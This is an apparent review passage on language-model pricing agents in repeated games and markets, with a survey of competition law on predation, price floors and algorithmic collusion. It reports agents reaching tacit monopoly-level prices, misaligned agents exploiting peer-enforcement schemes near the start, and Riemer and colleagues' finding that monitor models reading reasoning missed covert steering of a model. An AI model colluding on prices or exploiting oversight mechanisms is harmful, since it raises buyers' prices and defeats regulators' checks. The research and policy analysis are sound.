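Sellers might also misuse a system that lets them penalize each other for breaking rules. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, even when they were not trained or instructed to. A regulator that relied on complaints from rival pricing agents would face the same risk. An alternative to punishing violations is to prevent them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe a marketplace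 of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions. A mediator like this could address broken promises between a buyer and a seller, but it would not stop sellers from keeping their prices high together, because each trade could still go through as agreed.

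## Why different models respond differently to the same costs

A cost that changes one model's behaviour may leave another's almost unchanged. GPT-4o mini and Claude mostly stopped cutting prices under the five-point charge, while DeepSeek and Gemini mostly did not. Anto and Vazquez found that the most effective form of oversight differed by model. A model might weigh the payoffs, follow a general tendency to cooperate or compete left over from its training, or react to the particular words and numbers in the prompt.

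These explanations lead to different predictions. A player that weighs payoffs should behave the same way whether the payoffs are in cents or dollars, and should cooperate less when later rounds matter less to it. A player with a fixed tendency should show it in every game. Most of the experiments that can test these predictions did not penalize any action, so they show how models differ without penalties.

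### The same game in larger numbers

Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by ten changes none of the incentives. The critical discount factor, (T − R)/(T − P), stays the same because the factor of ten cancels out. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave the same when payoffs are scaled.

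Each of five models played ten-round games against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and asked the agent to keep its total penalty low. If both agents cooperated, each received a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, it received 0 and its partner received 10. The researchers multiplied these numbers by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompt in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games.

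The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors. The last two columns give the rate under the "cooperative" instruction minus the rate under the "selfish" one, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Effect of "cooperative", no penalty above 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
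| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the size of the penalties by more than chance could explain, but not always in the same direction. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the penalties grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. These changes partly cancel out, so the average across the five models varied by only 15 points.

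Han and colleagues compared the models with a simulated population in which players copy more successful strategies, using the same kind of formula as the diner's dilemma experiment. Multiplying the payoffs matters in the simulation because it enlarges the differences that drive copying. Between the smallest and largest factors, the share of simulated players who always defect rose from 27 to 100 percent. In the language-model games, the share of play that most resembled constant defection fell from 44 to 28 percent, mainly because of GPT and Grok. However, the simulation describes how strategies spread through copying, which the language models were not doing. It is more telling that the models' cooperation changed even though multiplying the payoffs left their incentives the same.

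The general level of cooperation is also hard to explain as self-interested calculation. The prompt specified that the game had ten rounds, so players who cared only about their own penalties, and expected the same of each other, would have defected in every round.

When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the persona instruction called them selfish. The models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, as it does when describing a suspect in an interrogation. But that would not explain why Claude and Gemini followed the instruction as expected when the penalties were larger.

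Each model's sensitivity to the size of the numbers also varied about twofold between languages, and English produced the largest changes in four of the five models. The comparison between languages is flawed because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. Number formatting seems to matter less. Writing Gemini's penalties with three decimal places instead of two moved its cooperation rate by about 1 point, while raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 moved it by about 10 points.

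If a charge of 5 works in a game with payoffs around 10, a designer cannot assume that a charge of 500 will work in the same game with payoffs around 1,000. Tran and Yu saw a similar problem in the pricing market, where multiplying all amounts by ten sharply lowered some models' collusion indices.

Retaliation may also influence these models less than theory assumes. All five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. Grok cooperated 69 percentage points more often after cooperating than after defecting, but only 19 points more often after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. The two differences were closest for Claude, at 29 and 24 points.

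### Four models in a market with four sellers

Prices show the same variety. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) extended the standard market to four sellers, which lowers the Nash price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four companies, each set to its lowest reasoning level. The agents had a shortened version of prompt P1, saw all four prices and played for 200 rounds.

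The table shows markets in which four copies of one model competed, with 20 runs per model. The index is based on profits over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as near monopoly if the index is at least 0.6, and as overpriced if the average price is more than 0.30 above the monopoly price.

| Four copies of | Average price | Collusion index | Runs near monopoly | Overpriced runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
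| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 16 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4 | 14 |

Claude and Gemini thus captured 79 and 72 percent of the gain from monopoly pricing. GPT captured none of it because its prices usually drifted above the monopoly level, not because its agents competed. At those prices, buyers pay more than a cartel would charge, and so many of them leave that the sellers earn little. The GPT agents' plans contained rules for staying close to their rivals' prices but no calculation of profit, so prices followed whichever seller had last changed its own.

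The numbers in the prompt may have influenced the opening prices. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. The prompt gave a unit cost of 1 and allowed prices from 0 to 5, so 2.50 is the middle of the allowed range and 3.00 is halfway between the cost and the upper limit. The experiment used only one prompt, so this could be a coincidence. The opening price mattered because four Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, where each seller earns less than half the Nash profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

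Worry about price wars does not explain the ranking. Across all of Lee's markets, DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53 percent of rounds and Claude's in 4 percent, yet Claude's own markets were far more collusive.

### The seller that holds the price up earns less

Lee also ran mixed markets, with either two sellers from each of two models or one seller from each of the four. A market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.73, while the two models averaged 0.48 in single-model markets. Gemini opened at a high price and came down to a fairly high level, and DeepSeek settled just below it.

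DeepSeek gained more from this than Gemini did. The Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. By the demand formula, a price 6 cents lower brings a seller about 27 percent more customers, so a DeepSeek seller earns about 18 percent more per round than a Gemini seller, despite the smaller margin on each sale. The profit-based index was 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers and 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. Among themselves, the DeepSeek sellers had reached only 0.24.

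The Gemini sellers could have removed this disadvantage by matching the lower price. They answered about half of new undercuts with a price cut of their own in the first 30 rounds, but only 22 percent after that. Lee connects this pattern to the theory of price leadership, in which the firm that sets a high price loses customers to followers that charge slightly less. The leader imposed little cost on the followers, so the high price depended little on enforcement.

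In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When all four models shared a market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and Gemini again earned less than both. The effect of mixing models on prices is less certain. Claude and DeepSeek together had an index of 0.33, below their average of 0.52, and the four-model market had an index of 0.02. Given the number of comparisons, most of these differences could be due to chance, although the drop in the four-model market passed one of the two main tests.

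One model with unstable prices can also destabilize the other models' prices. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT and in 11 of 100 runs with it. When one seller keeps changing its price, the others have trouble telling a deliberate price cut from drift, so they cannot reliably punish deliberate cuts.

### Unequal patience and unequal information

Lee's sellers all had the same instructions. Keppo and colleagues varied the instructions and the data, guided by an extension of the grim-trigger condition. Each seller must be patient enough to prefer the high price, so one impatient seller is enough to end collusion. A seller also needs to fear detection. If the rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, the condition becomes

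$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{(T-R)+\rho\,(R-P)}.$$

With the canonical payoffs, the threshold is 0.5 when the rival notices every cut and 0.67 when it notices half of them.

The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient sellers a discount factor of 0. The table gives average prices in the two-seller market and their distance from the Nash price of 1.47. The DeepSeek figures come from ten runs per condition and the GPT figures from five.

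| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| Both impatient | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |

Both models moved in the direction that theory predicts, but GPT-5-mini moved much too far. An impatient seller has no reason to charge less than the Nash price, yet GPT-5-mini's impatient pairs charged 1.05. At that price each seller earns about 2 per round, compared with 22 at the Nash price. Its patient pairs charged 2.31, which is above the monopoly price and earns each seller about 24 instead of 34. GPT-5-mini seems to have used the discount factor as a cue to price high or low rather than as a weight in a calculation. Patient pairs given a written instruction to avoid collusion also charged almost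 exactly what the impatient pairs had charged.

DeepSeek's prices look more like the result of calculation, though not entirely. In one run with unequal patience, the patient seller settled at about 1.65 and the impatient one at 1.60. The most profitable reply to 1.65 is about 1.55, so the impatient seller gave up some profit. That reply is also above the Nash price, so a seller that keeps its price high can raise its rival's price without making a threat.

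When one seller could not see the other's prices, the better-informed seller took advantage. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the less-informed seller kept its price at 1.60 even when its rival tried a higher one. The rival then undercut it at 1.55.

Differences in model size had little effect on the final price. A 32B seller and a 14B seller settled at 21 percent above the Nash price, but took 458 rounds to do so instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader because it held a steady price while the smaller one experimented. In the run they describe, however, the larger model eventually charged 1.75 and the smaller one 1.80. Unlike Gemini in Lee's market, this leader ended up with the larger share of customers.

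Keppo and colleagues' figures for larger DeepSeek markets understate how far prices were above the competitive level, because they compare every market with the two-seller Nash price. The Nash price falls as sellers are added, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Prices in these markets were therefore about 46, 23 and 15 percent above the Nash price, rather than 36, 11 and 3, so even five sellers did not reach the competitive price. The three sellers charged 2.00 on average, exactly the monopoly price for a market of three, but we can't tell from the price alone whether they chose it for that reason or because it is a round number.

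### Cooperation with and without a future

Repeated dilemmas can also show whether models cooperate for the sake of later rounds. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models differed little in games of coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

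Part of that gap may come from differences in the models' opponents. The cheaper models played both one another and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, while the nine leading models played only the fixed programs. A model that rewards cooperation will cooperate more often against friendlier opponents. The opening round avoids this problem because nobody has moved yet. In that round, Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time.

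The models were told the game would last ten rounds. Their choices in the last round reveal more about their motives, because no one can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds. Affonso suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may simply not reason backwards from the end. A penalty for defecting might keep a player like Gemini 3 Pro cooperating to the end.

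Some other models cooperated little or no more when they would meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56 percent of rounds with a fixed partner and 29 percent when their partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions, Gemma fell only from 93 percent with a fixed partner to 88 percent with changing ones, and Phi rose from 28 to 50 percent. The prospect of retaliation by the same partner therefore cannot explain Qwen's cooperation.

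In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told agents that the game had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round. Language models competed with classic strategies in a population of 24, and strategies that scored well gained copies. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation after a defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these styles "strategic fingerprints". However, they ran each main condition only once, and the models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and are now old.

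### Rankings that change from study to study

The rankings do not agree, as they should if each company gave its models a lasting character. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) extends a method by Willis, Du and Leibo in which a model writes complete strategies instead of choosing moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Software then simulated a population of 12 players in which the more successful types spread until only one remained.

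When the prompt described the game directly, aggressive players starting in equal numbers took over in 2 percent of simulations for each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. When each model also criticised and rewrote its strategies, this rose to 23 percent for Claude, 21 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for GPT. Changing the prompt therefore affected the results for Claude and Gemini more than switching between the three models did under the direct description. The method measures how well a model's aggressive strategies perform, not whether the model would choose to be aggressive. GPT-5.4 Mini looks very cooperative partly because the aggressive strategies it wrote under the direct prompt earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones.

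Each company's model also translated its own strategies into code, so a model could appear peaceful because it programmed poorly. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removed this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to translate strategies from four Chinese models. Aggressive players took over in 1 percent of simulations for Qwen3-Max and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cooperative players won most often in 6 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, but in 9 of 12 with a different translator.

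The table puts the main comparisons side by side. The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate (Affonso) | GPT-5 Nano 2%, GPT-5.4 48% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8%, Gemini 3 Flash 57% | Haiku 4.5 39%, Opus 4.6 72% |
| Cooperation rate across payoff sizes (Han and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 Nano 44–68% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 68–87% | Haiku 4.5 37–45% |
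| Share of the monopoly gain (Lee) | GPT-5 Nano, none | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% | Haiku 4.5 79% |
| Aggressive takeovers across prompts (Zúñiga Bolívar) | GPT-5.4 Mini 2–12% | Gemini 2.5 Flash 2–24% | Sonnet 4.6 2–23% |

Some conflicting results come from different versions of a company's models, but others come from a single model. Haiku 4.5 was the least cooperative of the five models in the payoff-scaling experiment and the most collusive seller in Lee's market. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected in Affonso's games but usually charged more than a monopolist would in Lee's market. GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6 percent of the time in Affonso's games but set very high prices as a patient seller. A high price can come from poor pricing as well as from cooperation, so a model's record in the prisoner's dilemma is a weak predictor of its behaviour in a market.

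How often a model cooperates after an opponent defects is a weak guide to how it will respond to a charge. In Affonso's games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated only 4 percent of the time after an opponent had defected, but under the five-point charge it cooperated in 66 percent of rounds against two persistently aggressive rivals.

### Training, reasoning and the newest models

Training can create such differences. Tran and Yu's small Qwen model learned to ignore price cuts or to match them, depending on the rival it had trained against. Companies' general training may have similar effects, as the four larger Claude models Affonso tested had cooperation rates within 2.5 percentage points of one another. But models from the same company can also differ widely. Cooperation fell from 50 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini, while it rose from 8 to 57 percent across Google's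 Flash models over a similar period. Successive versions differ in many ways, so these comparisons cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

More reasoning does not consistently make models more competitive. In Affonso's games, Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 to 40 percent of the time with or without extended reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27 percent of the time with it and 29 percent without. Li and Shirado, by contrast, found that OpenAI's reasoning model was less willing than GPT-4o to pay to punish others. Lee's models did almost no reasoning, so GPT-5 Nano's prices might stop drifting if it had more time to work out its profit.

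Calculation best explains why patient sellers set higher prices than impatient ones and why some models defect in a final round, but it cannot explain why changing the units alters cooperation. Experimenters could separate the effect of calculation from the effect of units by first changing the units while keeping the penalty proportional to the payoffs, and then changing only the penalty. A model that calculates would respond only to the second change.

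Most of the evidence comes from small or cheap models. The newest large models in these comparisons are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Affonso ran each only once per game and opponent. None of the comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, and earlier trends are a poor guide to how those would behave. For example, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, although the steep decline among OpenAI's small models had pointed towards almost no cooperation.

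## Rules that make low or high prices costly in real markets

A pricing agent in a real shop would face penalties for both low and high prices. Laws against predatory pricing and below-cost sales penalize low prices, while cartel law penalizes high prices only when sellers agreed on them. Platforms and the firms that deploy agents can add their own penalties.

### When a low price is illegal

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out a rival, then charging more once the rival has gone. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group*, a US plaintiff has had to prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost and that the seller had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses later. The Court did not specify which measure of cost to use, and lower courts often use average variable cost, which covers expenses that rise with output, such as stock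 and delivery.

The standard two-seller market illustrates why recoupment matters. A seller that charged 0.95, just below its cost of 1, would earn about 26 less per round than at the Nash price. If its rival could no longer cover its fixed costs and left, the survivor could charge about 1.80 and earn 33 more per round than at the Nash price. Eight rounds of monopoly would then make up for ten rounds of predation, provided that no new seller entered. If entry is easy, the seller can't recoup the lost profit, and buyers benefit from the low prices.

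EU law on predatory pricing applies only to dominant firms. In its 1991 *AKZO* judgment, the Court of Justice presumed prices below average variable cost to be abusive. Prices above that level but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The authority need not prove that the firm could later recoup its losses, so it can condemn a price that a US court would allow.

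The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, set out how it will assess conduct by dominant firms. The Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below a 40 percent market share (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A 2024 draft would have presumed that predatory pricing and four other practices were harmful. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the Commission revised that approach after heavy criticism, and the final text has applied since 10 October 2026. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the Commission still has considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful.

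These laws allow ordinary undercutting. A seller that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 still charges far more than its cost, and small sellers may charge even less.

### Did bans on below-cost sales raise prices?

Some countries and US states go further and ban sales below cost by any shop, dominant or not. The effect of these bans depends heavily on how the law defines cost.

France's Galland law, in force from 1997, barred retailers from selling a product below the supplier's invoice price, even if the supplier later paid a rebate. If a manufacturer invoiced a supermarket 10 for an article and paid back 3 at the end of the year, the article cost the supermarket 7, but the supermarket could not legally sell it for less than 10. The manufacturer could therefore set a price floor for every supermarket at once by raising the invoice price and the rebate together. By the mid-2000s, such rebates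 had reached roughly a third of the invoice price.

Biscourp, Boutin and Vergé studied the law in *The Effects of Retail Regulations on Prices* (2013). Before the law, groceries were cheaper where local shops competed harder. Afterwards, local competition was less closely linked to lower prices, and prices rose, as one would expect if shops could no longer compete on the price of the same brand. France later let retailers count the rebates, then raised the legal minimum price for food by 10 percent in 2019.

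In the standard market, a price floor set at the true cost of 1 would change nothing, because competing sellers already charge 1.47. With a floor of 1.60, each seller would want to undercut its rival but could not, so both would charge 1.60 and earn 27.3 instead of 22.3, without needing patience or any threat of retaliation.

The evidence on petrol is more favourable to minimum prices. Wisconsin requires a minimum markup of up to 9.18 percent, which adds about 28 cents to a wholesale price of $3.00 a gallon. *Do State Motor Fuel Sales-Below-Cost Laws Lower Prices?* (Skidmore, Peltier and Alm, 2005) compared US states over time and found that prices tended to fall somewhat after a state adopted such a law. *Price Controls and Market Structure* (Carranza, Clark and Houde, 2015) studied Québec's petrol price floor and found that more stations stayed in business and each sold less, but prices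 did not end up higher.

A price floor may thus keep small competitors open, and their presence may hold prices down. The French study is better evidence about a floor that suppliers can raise at will, while the petrol studies are better evidence about a floor tied to a public wholesale price. States choose when to pass such laws, so other changes in their petrol markets may explain part of the result. In the usual language-model experiment, no seller can go out of business, so researchers can measure what a penalty on low prices costs buyers but not whether it keeps competitors open.

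### Why cartel law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibit agreements that restrain competition, and the EU and UK rules also cover "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Prompers, Ford and colleagues explain in *Agentic AI* that purely parallel conduct is lawful. For example, two petrol stations can watch each other's signs and keep their prices high for years without breaking the law.

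In a classic 1962 argument, the legal scholar Donald Turner said that a seller that doesn't cut its price because it expects rivals to match the cut is responding sensibly to its market, and that a court cannot easily order it to set prices as if it had no rivals. Courts therefore look for evidence of contact between sellers, such as meetings, messages or exchanges of confidential plans.

Separate pricing agents may leave no such evidence. Each of Tran and Yu's GPT-5.2 sellers independently wrote itself rules for matching price cuts, based on prices it could see. No one at either firm would have made or accepted a proposal. The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm like an employee under the firm's direction, so the firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software. But the firm is liable only if the pricing is illegal. If two employees had set the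 same prices without any contact, their firms would not have broken cartel law either.

Collusion is easier to prove when competitors use a shared system. In *Eturas*, a Lithuanian travel booking system announced a cap on the discounts that agencies could offer through it. According to an account on Mondaq, agencies could be liable without an explicit agreement unless they publicly distanced themselves or reported the matter. The agencies had received the same message, whereas the sellers in the standard experiments see only each other's prices.

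### The position in late 2026

Governor Newsom signed AB 325, a California law on shared pricing software, on 6 October 2025, and it applies from 1 January 2026, as Pillsbury reports. The California Legislature's *AB 325* prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It separately prohibits coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The definition of a common pricing algorithm covers technology that two or more people use to process a competitor's data and influence prices, according to the Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763*.

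Two rivals that prompt the same language model with each other's prices might fit that definition. Even then, they would break the law only if they agreed to restrain trade or one firm coerced another. Paul Weiss adds that a firm's own proprietary tools remain unaffected. A procedural change may matter more for agents. A complaint now need only make an agreement plausible, without including facts that tend to exclude independent action. More cases may therefore reach the stage where a plaintiff can demand prompts and logs, although the plaintiff must still prove the agreement.

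The main federal case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The US Department of Justice sued in August 2024 and proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May that a federal judge had approved it. According to WSOC-TV, RealPage admits no wrongdoing in the approved final judgment, and North Carolina's own case continues. States have told the court that the federal deal does not end their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In October 2026, another court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate class action by renters, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

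The settlement bars RealPage from using competing landlords' nonpublic data when it generates a price, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can inspect the code during the settlement's seven-year term.

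The other part concerns how the software treated price cuts. The department alleged that RealPage combined a "hard floor", below which it would not recommend a rent, with a "soft ceiling" that recommendations could exceed. In effect, the software restricted aggressive pricing. Under the settlement, landlords must be able to let recommendations fall as far below the floor as they can rise above the ceiling, and any limit on daily changes must be the same for increases and decreases.

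The agents in the standard experiments would already comply with the data rules, because a rival's posted price is public. A settlement designed for a common adviser that uses confidential data therefore does little to restrain separate agents that learn from public prices.

*AI and collusion*, published by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 4 March 2026, distinguishes rivals that use software to carry out an agreement, rivals that share data through a common provider, "predictable agents" that follow leaders and punish price cuts, and autonomous systems that learn to coordinate. Cartel law applies to predictable agents only where there is an agreement or concerted practice. But the CMA can also open a market investigation and remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms had any understanding. This is the clearest existing way to address tacit collusion by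 separate agents, though it leads to remedies for the market rather than fines for past conduct.

The CMA advises firms to test how their agents respond to different wordings and to consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. It has also opened an investigation into data sharing by Hilton, IHG and Marriott through an analytics tool. It had not reached a view on whether they broke the law when Osborne Clarke published *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) in April. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* lists a joint statement by UK regulators, dated 30 October 2026, about people's personal agents.

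The European Commission has confirmed several investigations into algorithmic pricing, according to Freshfields' *EU Steps Up on Algorithmic Pricing Cartels*. EU rules on agreements still apply to agents as they do to people, so they still don't cover tacit collusion, which involves no agreement.

### Proposals for AI sellers

In *Position*, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues argue that agents should pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions, because neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour. They could raise or lower a DeepSeek model's prices by adjusting its internal activity, but seven language models that read its reasoning could not detect the adjustment. The correlation between their judgements and the adjustment was 0.025, which is indistinguishable from zero.

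One weakness of certification is that collusion depends on the rival as well as the agent, so an agent might pass against one opponent and collude with another. Tran and Yu's sellers trained against tit-for-tat kept prices high together even though neither would punish a price cut. An agent might also change after an update. A certifier could partly address these problems by testing each agent against a range of rivals, forcing price cuts, and retesting after every major change. Riemer and colleagues themselves expect an adequate test to be difficult to design.

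In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) propose that firms disclose their prompts and simulate the market before deployment. They ran two Gemini agents in a market with two products. With a neutral prompt about efficiency, the agents divided the products completely between them after two rounds. With a prompt about dominating the competition, they partly specialised after five. Jain and Kiran apparently tested each prompt only once, and specialisation does not necessarily raise prices.

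If harmless-sounding prompts can produce coordination, an auditor will not detect it by reading them. Firms will also resist revealing commercial secrets. Simulation is the better part of the proposal because an inspector can run a prompt confidentially and measure the resulting prices. Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, suggest in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* that regulators run such simulations themselves. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 in English and Portuguese and found that the language influenced the outcome. An audit in English might therefore misjudge an agent that works in Portuguese.

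Damages tied to the overcharge lowered prices in Garra's simulation. Under US law, injured buyers can claim treble damages only after they prove a violation. An automatic charge on agents would remove the need for proof, but it could penalize a firm whose high price reflected rising costs or a popular product. An authority could limit the charge to markets where an investigation had found coordination, and estimate the competitive price there. That would be fairer to sellers but much slower than Garra's regulator, which acted every round.

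Limits on data sharing are the proposal closest to current law, but they don't cover public prices. Hiding a rival's prices from one seller lowered the average price in Keppo and colleagues' market, but real sellers could look up each other's prices as easily as customers, who need those prices to find the cheapest shop. A rule might instead restrict fast automated feeds between sellers, which would slow retaliation without hiding prices from buyers. None of the pricing experiments described here tested delaying sellers' access to rivals' prices.

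The CMA cites Keppo and colleagues for the idea that more varied agents reduce the risk of collusion. But the outcome in Lee's mixed markets depended on which models were combined, so variety can't be assumed to be a remedy in itself. A regulator could reasonably worry about a market where every seller uses the same agent, but it would need to test a particular mixture before recommending it.

### A constructed example: a cautious agent and a fee for changing prices

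In an invented example that uses profits from the standard market, two shops, North and South, both charge the monopoly price of 1.925 and earn 33.7 a round. Hoping to prevent losses, North's manager tells its agent to "avoid destructive price cuts". The agent treats any large cut as forbidden.

The instruction works like a fine for aggressive pricing, although no money is paid, because the agent gives up the extra 7.5 it could earn by cutting its price to 1.66. If South has no such instruction and makes that cut, North's profit falls to about 20, which gives North good reason to drop the rule. If South's agent has the same instruction, both shops can stay at 1.925 without either having to retaliate. Buyers are therefore most at risk when competitors adopt the same wording, perhaps from one software vendor's template.

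US enforcers have made a similar distinction for landlords. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, filed on 6 July, would bar the company from using outside software with a built-in price floor or limit on price decreases. It makes an exception for limits that Willow Bridge or the property's owner selects manually without using competitors' confidential data. The vendor would also have to certify that its product complies, but the certification would cover the product's features and data rather than how it behaves against rivals.

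Now suppose the shops have no such instructions but sell through a platform that charges 4 for every price change, to discourage confusing fluctuations.

| Move from a shared price of 1.925 | Gain in that round before fees | Fees | Gain after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| North cuts to 1.66 for one round, then returns | 7.5 | 8 | −0.5 |
| North cuts to 1.66 and stays there | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| South matches North's lasting cut | 9.3 | 4 | 5.3 |

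The fee makes a brief sale unprofitable even if South doesn't respond, while South can still afford to match a lasting cut. Once South has matched, each shop earns about 29.3, less than before the cut. The fee therefore discourages price cuts without removing the threat of retaliation. But it also applies to increases, so if the shops started at the Nash price, it would make it more expensive for either to try a higher price.

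Real platforms have used comparable rules. Agencies on *Eturas* had to take extra technical steps to exceed the 3 percent discount cap. Many marketplaces have barred sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* calls the broadest version of such a clause "functionally a tax on price competition" when shopping agents compare every channel. The EU bans the largest platforms from using these clauses, while US courts have been more permissive.

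To call North's instruction harmful, an investigator would need to run its agent many times with and without the sentence, against the same rivals, and find higher prices with it. The investigator could also lower North's costs in the simulation and check whether the agent still passes any of the saving on to buyers. Even a clear price effect would not prove a cartel without evidence of coordination, such as messages between the shops or a vendor that promised each shop that the other would show restraint.

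The best evidence on the platform's fee would come from introducing it for some product categories before others. If the fee were harmful, the categories with it would have higher average prices and lower sales, after allowing for changes in cost. Fewer price changes alone would not show harm, since stable prices can also be low. The investigator should also compare the fee with the platform's cost of processing a price change, and ask whether a limit on price increases alone would have prevented the confusion.
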